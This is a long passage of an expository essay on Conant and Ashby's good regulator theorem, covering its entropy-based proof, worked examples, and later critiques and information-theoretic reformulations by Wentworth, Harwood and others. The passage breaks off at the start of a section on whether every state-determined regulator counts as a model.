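# The good regulator theorem: its critics and its information-theoretic successors

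## The theorem and the ideas it uses

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, such as an airport's control tower or the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood warm. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the theorem in 1970 in a paper whose title is also its claim, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." The proof takes about a page and needs only elementary probability and one property of Shannon's entropy.

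### What Conant and Ashby wanted to know

Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who for many years did his theoretical work as a private hobby. He began a journal in 1928, while a medical student, and it had grown to more than 7,000 pages when he stopped in March 1972, according to the British Library's *Pioneering cybernetics* (2016). In March 1948 he got his homeostat working. It was an electromechanical machine that could adapt its own behaviour, and it caused a minor sensation in the newspapers. His second book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), introduced the law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to match the different disturbances. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*, the book influenced Conant, who worked in information engineering at the university's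 Chicago campus. Ashby worked at the Urbana campus until he retired in 1970. Conant later edited his papers as *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981).

Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, tied regulation closely to the information that a regulator shares with the system it works against. Engineers and scientists were already modelling systems as varied as the air traffic around New York and the hormones of pregnant sheep, but only in the hope that a model might help, and a sceptical sponsor could always reply that another method would do better. Building on the 1969 paper, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, asked whether modelling might be a necessary part of regulation.

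Conant and Ashby wrote for designers and for people who study the brain. A designer starting work on, for example, an airport control system might first model the flow of aircraft. If a model is necessary, the designer knows to begin by building one and need not fear that someone will later judge the work a waste of time. Many people had suggested that the brain works by building models of its environment, but so far as Conant and Ashby knew, nobody had offered this as more than a possibility. A proof that a model is necessary would tell experimenters what to look for. Hydraulic engineers know enough about pumping to work out what a heart ought to do and to measure how efficiently it does it, and Conant and Ashby hoped that a theory of regulation would supply a similar standard for the brain, a "theoretical neurology". By the end of the paper, they considered it settled that the brain "must"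 model its environment.

### System, regulator and outcome

Their main illustration is a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. The disturbances are the bird's angle of approach, the wind, the changing light and the hunter's awkward stance. They feed into the dynamics of bird and gun, which make up the system. The regulator is the activity in the hunter's brain. System and regulator together produce a hit or a miss, and the hunter regulates well if the shot hits the bird whatever the disturbances.

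The theorem itself needs only three variables:

- S is the state of the system. It is random, with a fixed distribution p(S) that gives the relative frequency of each state. (Conant and Ashby's own word for the system is the "reguland".)
- R is the action of the regulator. The same letter serves for the regulator itself.
- Z is the outcome. S and R jointly fix it, with no further randomness, through a known function ψ, so that Z = ψ(R, S).

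A regulator's policy is the conditional distribution p(R|S), which gives the probability of each action in each state of the system. A policy may be random. For example, in state s the regulator might take action r₁ with probability 0.7 and r₂ with probability 0.3. If the policy instead assigns exactly one action to each state, the regulator is state-determined, meaning that its action is a function of the system's state. The designer can choose any policy, but cannot change p(S) or ψ. Allowing any policy of the form p(R|S) assumes that the regulator's action can depend on the exact state of the system, with none of it hidden from the regulator or observed with noise.

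Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal when its policy minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). They knew of other measures of success and chose this one partly because it still works when people can classify outcomes but not measure them, as with the species of fish in a trawl.

### Entropy, mutual information and posterior

Entropy is Shannon's measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For an outcome Z it is

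H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and the answer comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0.

The proof relies on the fact that entropy falls when probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. If outcomes z₁ and z₂ have probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂, and an amount Δ moves from the second to the first while the rest of the distribution stays fixed, the entropy H changes with Δ at the rate log₂[(p₂ − Δ)/(p₁ + Δ)]. The fraction is below 1 for any positive Δ, so the rate is negative and H falls. For example, shifting a 60/40 split to 70/30 lowers the entropy from 0.971 bits to 0.881.

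Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R),

where H(S|R) is the average entropy that remains in S once R is known. If S is equally likely to be any of four states (2 bits), and R reveals only whether S is among the first two, then 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. Conant's 1969 paper used an older name for this quantity, "transinformation".

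A posterior is the probability distribution over states given some evidence. For an observation X, the posterior is P(S|X), which can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Suppose that 10% of machines have a fault, and that a warning light comes on in 90% of faulty machines and 20% of fault-free ones. When the light is on, the probability of a fault is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one third. The 1970 theorem does not need posteriors, because its regulator can respond to S directly. They matter when the regulator has to work from an observation that leaves S uncertain.

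### The statement and the proof

In Conant and Ashby's terms, the simplest optimal regulator produces events R that "are related to the events S by a mapping" h from S to R. A mapping assigns exactly one action to each state, though it may assign the same action to several states. The theorem is therefore that, among the policies that minimize H(Z), the simplest are lookup tables. Conant and Ashby introduce the word "model" when interpreting this result, and they use it in a much weaker sense than most readers would expect from the title. They call the best regulator a model of the system only in that its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

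The proof has two steps. The first is a lemma that, under an optimal policy, all the actions the regulator ever takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome.

Suppose instead that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes takes r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes z₁ and z₂. Let z₁ be at least as likely overall as z₂. If the regulator takes r₁ slightly more often in state s and r₂ slightly less often, with p(S) and its policy in every other state unchanged, the only effect on the outcomes is that some probability moves from z₂ to z₁. Moving probability to an outcome that is already at least as likely lowers H(Z). This contradicts the assumption that the original policy was optimal, so the lemma holds.

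An optimal regulator may still be random after this. If two actions have the same effect in state s, the regulator can choose between them at random without affecting the outcome. The second step removes this randomness by selecting, for each state, one of the actions the policy uses there and giving it probability 1. By the lemma, all of those actions led to the same outcome, so p(Z) does not change and the new policy is still optimal. Its probabilities are all ones and zeros, which makes it a mapping from S to R. Conant and Ashby call it the simplest optimal policy "in an obvious sense", by which they mean only that it has no unnecessary randomness.

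Conant and Ashby conclude from this that, in practice, the search for the best regulator can be limited to mappings from states to actions. With three states and three actions there are infinitely many random policies but only 27 mappings, and at least one of the 27 does as well as any other policy. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, because they choose at random between actions when the choice doesn't affect how well they regulate. They set these regulators aside as unnecessarily complex.

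Ashby may already have had the idea that a regulator gains nothing from randomness. In a journal entry from February 1960, quoted in his daughter Jill's *Biography* on ashby.info, he concluded that "no regulator can be more effective than the state-determined system". He generally used "state-determined system" for a system whose present state fixes what it does next. This is not quite the property in the 1970 theorem, but the two ideas are close.

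### An example with three states

Let S be 0, 1 or 2, each with probability one third. The regulator can also choose 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is Z = S + R mod 3, the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. This table gives every outcome:

| | R = 0 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S = 0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **S = 1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **S = 2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that ignores the system and picks R uniformly at random leaves all three outcomes equally likely, so H(Z) = log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The mutual information I(S;R) between its action and the state is 0. If the regulator instead uses R = −S mod 3 (0 in state 0, 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2), the outcome is always 0 and H(Z) = 0. The action then determines the state exactly, so I(S;R) is the full 1.585 bits.

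A slightly worse policy illustrates the lemma. If the regulator tosses a fair coin to choose between R = 0 and R = 1 whenever S = 0, and behaves perfectly otherwise, outcome 0 has probability 5/6 and outcome 1 has probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.650 bits. Choosing R = 0 with probability 3/4 when S = 0 lowers the entropy to 0.414 bits, and always choosing R = 0 in that case lowers it to 0.

The second step of the proof is not needed in this example, because within any one row of the table the three actions lead to three different outcomes. It becomes relevant if we add a fourth action, R = 3, which has the same effect as R = 0. A regulator that tosses a coin between 0 and 3 in state 0 still achieves zero entropy. This regulator is still successful under the theorem, which implies only that a simpler one does equally well.

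In the original example, the mappings R = 1 − S and R = 2 − S (both mod 3) also reach zero entropy, holding the outcome at 1 and 2 respectively. Conant and Ashby noticed that different optimal policies can produce different outcome distributions, but assumed that they do not, to keep the proof short. The assumption is harmless because both steps of the proof work starting from any optimal policy.

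The theorem does not require perfect regulation, which is not always possible. If the action R = 2 is removed, the regulator can choose only 0 or 1 and cannot bring all three states to the same outcome, as the law of requisite variety implies. It can bring at most two of them together. It can take R = 1 in state 0 and R = 0 in state 1, so that both give Z = 1, and in state 2 it can get either Z = 2 or Z = 0. The entropy is 0.918 bits either way. To keep it that low, the regulator must always make the same choice in state 2, even though the two choices are equally good, because choosing by a fair coin would spread the last third of the probability over two outcomes and raise the entropy to 1.252 bits.

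The same cut-down example shows how the best mapping can depend on p(S). If state 0 becomes rare, with probability 0.1 against 0.45 for each of the others, the regulator does better to give states 1 and 2 the same outcome, by taking R = 1 in state 1 and R = 0 in state 2. Conant and Ashby write that if the system's statistics drift slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which p(S) is nearly constant, and the mapping changes with the system.

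### Two lines of response

Some readers have asked what the proof establishes, especially whether a mapping from states to actions deserves to be called a model, given how much the paper's title and its remarks about the brain seem to imply. Others have kept the paper's original question but changed the theorem. They give the regulator a noisy or partial view of the system, a limited memory, or a goal that it learns only after making its observation, and then try to prove what information about the system it must carry.

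## Entropy as the measure of good regulation

The 1970 proof depends on measuring success by the entropy of the outcome. Conant and Ashby first discuss two other measures, and for most everyday regulators one of these is closer to what people want.

### Three criteria of success

Under the first criterion, a regulator succeeds if the outcome falls in a set of good outcomes, G, whatever the disturbance, as when the hunter hits the bird from every angle and in every wind. Conant and Ashby took this criterion from Gerd Sommerhoff, who published it in 1950, and write that it "undoubtedly covers the great majority of cases of accepted regulation". The second applies when outcomes lie on a numerical scale and requires a small root-mean-square (r.m.s.) error, the square root of the average squared deviation. The third, which the theorem uses, requires a small H(Z).

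Entropy works even for outcomes that people can only classify, such as species of fish, and this is a good reason to prefer it to r.m.s. error. It is no reason to prefer it to the good set, because Sommerhoff's version doesn't need a numerical scale either, as Conant and Ashby point out themselves. Entropy does have the advantage of coming in degrees. If no regulator can keep every outcome in G, then by the first criterion they all fail, whereas H(Z) still ranks them. (The probability of landing in G would rank them too, but Conant and Ashby don't consider it.)

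Conant and Ashby say that for numerical outcomes, entropy and r.m.s. error "tend to be similar", since both are zero when the outcome is constant. That holds only if error is measured from the outcome's own average rather than from a target. A room that stays at 350°F never deviates from its average, but it is always 280 degrees above a target of 70°F.

R.m.s. error and entropy can rank regulators in opposite orders when they are above zero, as Conant and Ashby concede in a parenthesis. Suppose one thermostat is always a hundredth of a degree off, too warm half the time and too cool the other half. Another is exactly right 99% of the time and 100 degrees too hot the remaining 1%. The first has an r.m.s. error of 0.01 degrees and an entropy of 1 bit. The second has an r.m.s. error of 10 degrees but an entropy of only 0.081 bits, so it is much better when measured by entropy.

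### Requisite variety

Ashby was already counting outcomes in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where he used "variety" for the number of distinct elements in a set, or for the logarithm of that number. His law of requisite variety puts a lower limit on the variety of the outcomes. Suppose that under any single action, different states lead to different outcomes, as in the remainder table above. A regulator with one action then leaves as many outcomes as there are states, and a regulator with k actions can at best divide that number by k. With three states and two actions, the limit is 3/2, so at least two outcomes remain.

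The same law has a version for entropy:

H(Z) ≥ H(S) − H(R).

The entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is at least the entropy of the state, H(S), minus the entropy of the regulator's action, H(R), because the action and the outcome together determine the state. When outcomes are equally likely, entropy is the logarithm of their number, so H(Z) extends Ashby's count to outcomes that occur with unequal frequency. A later bound on entropy reduction uses the information that the regulator has about the state.

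Neither entropy nor a count of outcomes shows which outcomes occurred, but entropy can still rule out some goals. If G contains k outcomes, a regulator that always keeps the outcome in G has an entropy H(Z) of at most log₂ k. So if the lowest entropy that any policy can reach is above log₂ k, no regulator can always keep the outcome in G. The converse does not hold, because a regulator that achieves zero entropy may never keep the outcome in G.

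### Steady outcomes that nobody wants

Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, gives the example of a thermostat that almost always brings the room to 350°F. The entropy of the temperature is close to zero, so by the 1970 definition the thermostat is a good regulator.

The main objection to the entropy criterion is that it can rank a regulator whose results are always bad above one whose results are sometimes good. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a post by John Wentworth, gives the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clean them succeeds only some of the time, while one that does nothing leaves them dirty every day. If cleaning works on nine days in ten, the entropy of the outcome is 0.469 bits, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Because the criterion favours lower entropy, it ranks the regulator that does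 nothing higher.

Another commenter replies that "good" in the title only means good at keeping the output regular, and correctly notes that Conant and Ashby state this definition openly. But the paper also draws a conclusion about the brain as a regulator for its owner's survival. Survival is a set of good outcomes in Sommerhoff's sense, and low entropy doesn't guarantee it, because death is an extremely steady outcome.

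A footnote in Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives a better defence, which Thobani credits to a reviewer. Conant and Ashby may have believed that the hard part of regulation is confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where the range should lie is more a matter of choice. Thobani himself suggests that if G is narrow enough, keeping Z inside it will in practice require minimizing H(Z).

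The defence works for the original example with three states, where the policies −S, 1 − S and 2 − S all reach zero entropy with different outcomes. The designer can first work out how to keep the outcome steady, then choose the target just by adding a constant to every action. Many thermostats work this way over their normal range, since the user changes the target with a dial and the mechanism stays the same.

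In the dirty streets example, the designer can't choose the target afterwards from among the policies with the lowest entropy, because no policy keeps the streets clean every day. Keeping the outcome steady is trivial there, and the only difficulty is reaching the right one.

Commenters on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* disagree about whether low entropy indicates good regulation, using the example of a thermostat meant to keep a room at 25°C. One thermostat leaves the room anywhere between −25°C and 75°C with equal probability, which averages 25°C. A better one keeps the temperature in a narrow band around 25°C, and the defender of entropy takes this as evidence that lower entropy is usually part of achieving a goal. The critic answers that a thermostat with an equally narrow band around 40°C has the same low entropy. In whole degrees, the wide spread has an entropy of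 6.66 bits, and a band of three equally likely temperatures has 1.585 bits wherever it is centred. The r.m.s. errors from 25°C are about 29 degrees for the wide spread, 15 for the band around 40°C and 0.8 for the band around 25°C. Here narrowing the spread reduces the error even with the wrong target, but moving the band to 25°C reduces it further without changing the entropy, H(Z).

### Why entropy is not an average over cases

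A separate difficulty is that the entropy of the outcome depends on how the regulator's decisions combine across cases. Let S be a fair coin, and suppose the regulator can produce either Z = 0 or Z = 1 whichever way the coin lands. If it produces 0 on heads and 1 on tails, the entropy of the outcome is zero in each case, so the average over the two is also zero. But overall, Z is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit.

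The missing bit is the information that the outcome gives about the coin. In general,

H(Z) = H(Z|S) + I(S;Z),

where H(Z|S) is the average entropy within each state. In the 1970 setting a state-determined regulator always has H(Z|S) = 0, because the state fixes the action and the two together fix the outcome. All of the remaining entropy is then I(S;Z), so the best regulator is the one whose outcome reveals least about the state of the system.

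The best action on heads therefore depends on what the regulator does on tails. Producing 0 on heads is right if and only if the regulator also produces 0 on tails.

Expected utility doesn't have this interaction. If u(z) is the value of outcome z, then

E[u(Z)] = Σₛ p(s) Σᵣ p(r|s) u(ψ(r, s)),

and each state contributes its own separate term. The designer can go through the states one at a time and pick the action with the most valuable outcome in each. With three states and three actions that means three small comparisons, whereas for entropy the designer has to compare whole mappings. The frequencies p(S) also stop mattering, as long as the regulator sees the state exactly and every state has some chance of occurring. Under entropy they do matter: in the earlier example with only two actions, making state 0 rare changed the best action in state 1.

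The theorem changes slightly if the criterion is expected utility instead of entropy. Some lookup table still does as well as any random policy, but the lemma fails because an optimal regulator may choose at random between two different outcomes that are equally valuable.

Wentworth calls minimum entropy "a qualitatively different problem" for this reason. He proved his result about regulators with imperfect knowledge for expected utility, and left open whether it also holds for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved that it does.

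### The link between entropy and expected utility

The two criteria are closer than the coin example suggests. Let q be any probability distribution over outcomes. The quantity −log₂ q(z) is, roughly, the number of bits needed to record outcome z in a code designed for q, with short codewords for outcomes that q makes likely. If the outcomes actually follow a distribution p, the average length is

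E[−log₂ q(Z)] = H(Z) + D(p‖q),

where D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log₂[p(z)/q(z)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. So H(Z) is the smallest value that E[−log₂ q(Z)] can take for any choice of q.

Let q\* be the outcome distribution of a policy that minimizes entropy, and define the utility function u(z) = log₂ q\*(z). By the equation above, the average of −log₂ q\*(Z) under any other policy is at least that policy's own entropy, which is at least the entropy of q\*. Under the minimum-entropy policy, the average equals the entropy of q\*. That policy therefore maximizes expected utility for u.

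In the example with two actions and equally likely states, one optimal policy produces outcome 1 in states 0 and 1, and outcome 2 in state 2. Then q\* assigns probabilities of 2/3 to outcome 1, 1/3 to outcome 2 and zero to outcome 0. Their utilities are −0.585, −1.585 and minus infinity, respectively, and the expected utility is −0.918, the negative of the entropy. With these utilities fixed, the designer can again choose state by state, and makes the same choices as before.

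However, u comes from the solution. An equally good policy produces outcome 0 in state 2 and leads to a different u, which gives outcome 2 a utility of minus infinity. Whenever several outcome distributions tie for the minimum entropy, each has its own utility function. In the full example with three actions, one function gives outcome 0 a utility of zero and everything else minus infinity, and two others do the same for outcomes 1 and 2. The entropy criterion provides no basis for choosing between them. The designer also can't compromise by switching at random between two of these policies, because that would raise the entropy from 0 to 1 bit.

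A policy can also pass this test without having the lowest entropy. With two actions again, and probabilities of 0.1 for state 0 and 0.45 for each of the others, the old mapping gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.55 and outcome 2 a probability of 0.45. If the designer computes u from these figures, no state has a better action. But the entropy is 0.993 bits, and changing only state 1's outcome from 1 to 2 would lower it to 0.469, because states 1 and 2 would then have the same outcome. Measured by u, this change is a loss because outcome 2 is less likely than outcome 1 under the old mapping.

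The link shows that minimizing entropy is consistent with ordinary decision theory, in that someone with certain preferences would choose the same policy, but it doesn't show that those preferences are reasonable. The utility function u rates an outcome more highly the more often the regulator produces it. For a thermostat that always produces 350°F, u is therefore zero at 350°F and minus infinity at every comfortable temperature.

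Ortega and Braun's *A conversion between utility and information* derives a similar formula from axioms. It requires rewards to be real numbers, to add up across joint events, and to be higher for one event than another exactly when the first is more probable. The only functions that satisfy these axioms are r = k log Pr, with k positive, and expected utility is then negative entropy (per time step, for a process that runs over time). The result depends mostly on the last axiom, which Ortega and Braun motivate by imagining an observer who sees a system with no explicit reward signal and infers its preferences from what it tends to do. This may be a fair way to describe a system's behaviour, but the objection to the 350°F thermostat is that what a system usually does is not necessarily good.

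### Putting the target back

The same mathematics can start from a utility function that somebody actually holds. Wentworth, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, converts the utilities into a target distribution m, which gives high probability to outcomes with high utility. For a finite set of outcomes this is always possible, by setting m(z) proportional to 2 raised to the power αu(z), with α any positive number. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing

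E[−log₂ m(Z)] = H(Z) + D(p‖m).

The first term is small when the outcome is predictable, and the second is small when the outcomes resemble the target. The 1970 criterion includes only the first term.

Suppose that m gives 70°F a probability of about 1/2, 69°F and 71°F about 1/4 each, and 350°F one in a million. Three thermostats then compare as follows, in bits:

| Thermostat | H(Z) | D(p‖m) | Total |
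|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70°F | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 69, 70 or 71°F, equally often | 1.585 | 0.082 | 1.667 |
| Always 350°F | 0 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

Judged by entropy alone, the first and third are equally good and the second is the worst. Ranking them by the total gives the order most people would choose.

In the comments on Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a defender of entropy tried to keep it as the only criterion by attaching extra coin flips to each outcome, with more flips for worse ones. Bad outcomes then carry more randomness, so minimizing total entropy should amount to maximizing utility. Another commenter worked through the algebra and found that the total also includes the entropy of the original outcome. To cancel it, the number of flips has to depend on how probable each outcome is, which depends on the policy the designer is trying to choose. The flips also make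 the final outcome random even when the state and action are known. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the state and action determine the outcome, and the defender agreed that the proof doesn't cover this case.

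## What the proof shows and what the title claims

Even for a reader who accepts entropy as the measure of success, the theorem is weaker than the title of the paper. Conant and Ashby state their result in four places, and the wording changes each time:

| Place | Which regulators | What is true of them |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Every good one | It must be a model of the system |
| Abstract | Any that is "maximally both successful and simple" | It must be isomorphic with the system |
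| Theorem | The simplest optimal one | A mapping takes the system's states to its actions |
| Discussion | Any successful one in "a very wide class" | "A sufficiently similar model must have been built" |

The proof supports only the theorem as worded. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth writes that the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has ever seen on a maths paper.

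### "Every"

The exceptions are the regulators that Conant and Ashby set aside as unnecessarily complex. As Thobani notes in a footnote, the proof therefore shows that if a good regulator exists, some good regulator is a function of the system's state, but not that every good regulator is. So a designer can't assume that a regulator that works will be a lookup table.

The "some" version follows from the concavity of entropy. Any random policy is a mixture of lookup tables, and its outcome distribution is the same mixture of theirs. Concavity means that a mixture has at least the average entropy of the distributions that go into it, so at least one of the tables does as well as the random policy. In the example with three states, the regulator that tossed a coin in state 0 was an even mixture of two tables, with entropies of 0 and 0.918 bits. Its own entropy was 0.650 bits, which is higher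 than their average of 0.459 bits, so the table with zero entropy does better. The argument isn't specific to models and works for minimizing any concave function of the outcome distribution.

The title's "every" is correct if, in any given state, different actions always lead to different outcomes. The lemma then leaves an optimal regulator only one action per state, so it has to be a mapping. But ties, where different actions lead to the same outcome, are common in practice. A hunter with a double-barrelled gun who fires whichever barrel he feels like will hit the pheasant as often as one who always fires the left.

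### "Simple"

The abstract restricts the claim to simple regulators, which a reader would probably take to mean regulators that are cheap, small or easy to describe. Thobani interprets Conant and Ashby's "simplest" as minimizing H(R|S), the uncertainty that remains about the action once the state is known. This is zero exactly when the action is a function of the state. Since the lemma shows that removing the noise doesn't make regulation worse, the simplest optimal regulators are mappings by definition.

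All noise-free regulators are equally simple on this measure, whether the regulator is a table with a million arbitrary entries or a rule that fits on one line. In the earlier example with a fourth action that duplicates R = 0, six mappings achieve zero entropy, so all six count as "the simplest".

Thobani also objects that a noiseless regulator could take more work to design than a noisy one. Suppose a tank is safe as long as its valve opens between 40% and 60%. A cheap valve might stop at a different point in that range each time, while a valve that always stops at exactly 50% needs more precise machining. Yet Conant and Ashby would have to call the cheap valve unnecessarily complex.

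Their phrase is more reasonable when the variation comes from something other than noise. If the hunter fires the left barrel on Sundays and the right barrel on other days, anyone who knows the day can predict his action, but it still varies for a given state of bird and gun. The extra condition in his rule does not improve his shooting, and most people would call it unnecessary complexity.

### "Isomorphic"

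In group theory, where the term originated, an isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence h that preserves the group's operation, so that h(a·b) = h(a)·h(b). Two isomorphic groups are the same except for the names of their elements. A homomorphism also preserves the operation but may map several elements to the same one. Conant and Ashby define both, and also give versions for machines, in which corresponding states and inputs must lead to corresponding next states.

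The relation in their theorem is weaker than any of these. They write it as

ρ(i) = h[σ(i)],

where i is an input that reaches both the system and the regulator, σ(i) is the resulting state and ρ(i) is the resulting action. The function h doesn't have to be one-to-one. It has no operation to preserve either, since the theorem includes no rule for how one state follows another.

In their setting, some optimal regulators can't be isomorphic to the system in the ordinary sense. In the earlier example with three equally likely states and two actions, one optimal regulator takes R = 1 in state 0 and R = 0 in the other two. An observer who sees R = 0 can't tell which of those two states the system is in, and the action carries only 0.918 of the 1.585 bits in S. In the extreme case, h sends every state to the same action, so the regulator is constant.

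This matters for how Conant and Ashby hoped neurophysiologists would use the result. If a brain were isomorphic to its environment, a scientist could in principle infer the environment from the brain. A mapping from states to actions only guarantees the reverse inference, from the environment to what the brain does.

### What the regulator can see

Conant and Ashby introduce regulation with a diagram in which disturbances act on the system and also reach the regulator by some route. In the proof, the designer can choose any policy p(R|S), as if the regulator could observe the system's state S directly. Wentworth accuses them of explaining one problem and then solving another that isn't equivalent, without telling the reader. If X is what the regulator observes, they explain the problem of choosing p(R|X) but solve the problem of choosing p(R|S).

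Conant and Ashby regard the omission as a strength. They comment that the proof avoids "all mention of the inputs", and conclude that it applies however the regulator gets its information. But leaving out the inputs amounts to assuming that they are perfect. The lemma works by changing what the regulator does in one state while leaving its behaviour in all the others alone, which a regulator can't do if it can't tell that state from another.

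With a noisy observation, even the conclusion of the theorem can be false. Let S be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the regulator choose 0 or 1, and let Z be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The regulator sees X, which equals S nine times in ten. Only two policies minimize the entropy, R = X and R = 1 − X, and both give 0.469 bits. In either case the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes the other in the same state, and the outcomes differ. So no optimal regulator is a function of S. Nor is the variation unnecessary, because the only way to remove it without making the regulation worse is to buy a better sensor. (The action can still be a function of X, or of the posterior that X gives.)

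Merely hiding part of the state does less damage. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Alfred Harwood describes a system whose state is a string of ten bits, of which the regulator sees the first five. The 1970 proof doesn't cover this regulator, which has to treat all 32 strings with the same first five bits alike. But the argument from mixtures of lookup tables still works, using tables with 32 rows instead of 1,024. Some optimal regulator is therefore a function of the five visible bits, and so of the whole state.

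Wentworth also offers a more charitable reading. The 1970 proof holds if the regulator's input always contains enough information to work out S exactly, and he thinks Conant and Ashby intended this. In the comments on his post, he calls it an implicit assumption of their setup. Their diagram supports this reading because the disturbance fixes the state of the system, so a regulator that sees the whole disturbance can calculate the state and follow any policy p(R|S). On this reading, they solved the problem they described but didn't state this condition. The condition is hard to meet, since the hunter doesn't know the exact wind speed at the bird, and a brain rarely has enough information to work out the exact state of its surroundings.

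### Whether the best outcome distribution is unique

The 1970 proof assumes, for brevity, that all optimal policies produce the same outcome distribution, and Wentworth kept the assumption when he restated the argument.

Harwood gave a proof that does without it. Suppose that on some input the regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. The overall outcome distribution is then

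P = qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂,

where P₁ is the distribution that would result from always taking r₁ on that input, and P₂ the one from always taking r₂, with the rest of the policy unchanged. If P₁ has lower entropy than P₂, or the reverse, the regulator does best by always taking the corresponding action. If P₁ and P₂ are identical, the choice makes no difference.

Conant and Ashby assumed away the remaining case, in which P₁ and P₂ are different distributions with equal entropy. Any genuine mixture of the two has strictly higher entropy than either, so the regulator should stick to one action. An optimal regulator therefore randomizes only between actions that lead to the same outcome distribution, even when several distributions are optimal.

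### Attempts to restate the result

Some readers, including the mathematical physicist John Baez, couldn't work out what the theorem was. Baez discussed it in "The Internal Model Principle", a January 2016 post on his blog, Azimuth. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, he writes that he "got stuck" because Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and don't clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion. He instead offered his own guess at the theorem's "essential core".

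One obstacle was the formula with which Conant and Ashby define a good regulator for a set of good outcomes G:

ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ.

Here φ gives the state that each disturbance causes, ρ gives the regulator's response to each disturbance, and ψ gives the outcome. *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), a blog post written in reply to Baez, interprets the formula using the regulation games in Ashby's 1956 book. In a table of outcomes like the remainder table, ψ⁻¹(G) is the set of cells with good outcomes. For a given disturbance, φ selects a row, and the good cells in that row correspond to the actions that would succeed. The formula requires the regulator's response to be one of those actions.

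Read this way, the formula leads to a result close to the title without using entropy. If each row has exactly one good cell, the state determines what a successful regulator must do, so ρ(d) = h(φ(d)) for every disturbance d, and every good regulator is a mapping of the state. In the remainder table, this happens when only outcome 0 is good. If outcomes 0 and 1 are both good, each row has two acceptable actions. When several disturbances cause the same state, a regulator that senses the disturbance can then respond to them differently and still always succeed, in which case it is not a function of the state.

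Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, reports that he couldn't find an explanation of the theorem in any control theory textbook, and that a request for a rigorous proof on the question-and-answer site StackExchange had gone unanswered for five years. He thinks the result is a neat theorem about random variables and entropy, but that we don't learn much about models from it.

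A harsher assessment appeared in August 2022 on LessWrong, where Wentworth and Harwood also published their posts. According to it, the theorem is correct but trivial, and the claim that optimal action requires a model is false. It also states that the result holds for all optimal regulators, not only the simple ones, but the hunter who changes barrels on Sundays is a counterexample.

The proof is easy enough that "trivial" is a fair description of it, but the theorem isn't empty, because randomness helps in some situations. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so a player with a predictable rule loses to anyone who works it out. Conant and Ashby call the system the regulator's "opponent", but its probabilities p(S) stay fixed whatever the regulator does, which is part of why the regulator has nothing to gain from being unpredictable.

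### Conant and Ashby's defence of their definition

Conant and Ashby knew that much depended on the word "model". They begin with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which has the same proportions as the original at about a hundredth of the size, and which anyone would call a model. A model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights of the mountains, and a subway map keeps only the connections between stations. Among working models, electrons flowing through a network of conductors can accurately imitate underground water in Arizona, whereas a model sailing boat doesn't behave in proportion to a full-sized one. They found no natural boundary between models and other things in such series.

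Conant and Ashby turned to isomorphism hoping for something more exact, but found that it too had a series of definitions, each slightly looser than the last. They write that it might seem possible to make "practically any assertion one likes", including the one in their title, and then make it true by adjusting the definitions.

Conant and Ashby answer that the relation in the theorem is one case "sufficiently a whole to be worth special statement". They give no further argument for singling it out, but the relation is exact enough that anyone given a regulator's policy can check whether it holds. They also admit that it is only one case, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding what they had done. But in their discussion they return to the ordinary meaning of "model" when they write that the theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory". Checking that a regulator's actions are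 a function of the state doesn't reveal whether any person or learning process built a model to produce them.

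## Whether any state-determined regulator counts as a model

Plenty of things are functions of a system's state without being models of it in the ordinary sense. Critics of the theorem turn this into an argument:

1. By Conant and Ashby's definition, R is a model of S whenever R is a function of S.
2. A regulator that always takes the same action is a function of S, and so is one that simply copies S.
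3. A regulator of either kind may model nothing.
4. So a proof that some good regulator is a function of S is no evidence that good regulation needs a model.

The first two steps are true by definition, so the argument depends on the third.

### A fixed putter and a regulator that copies

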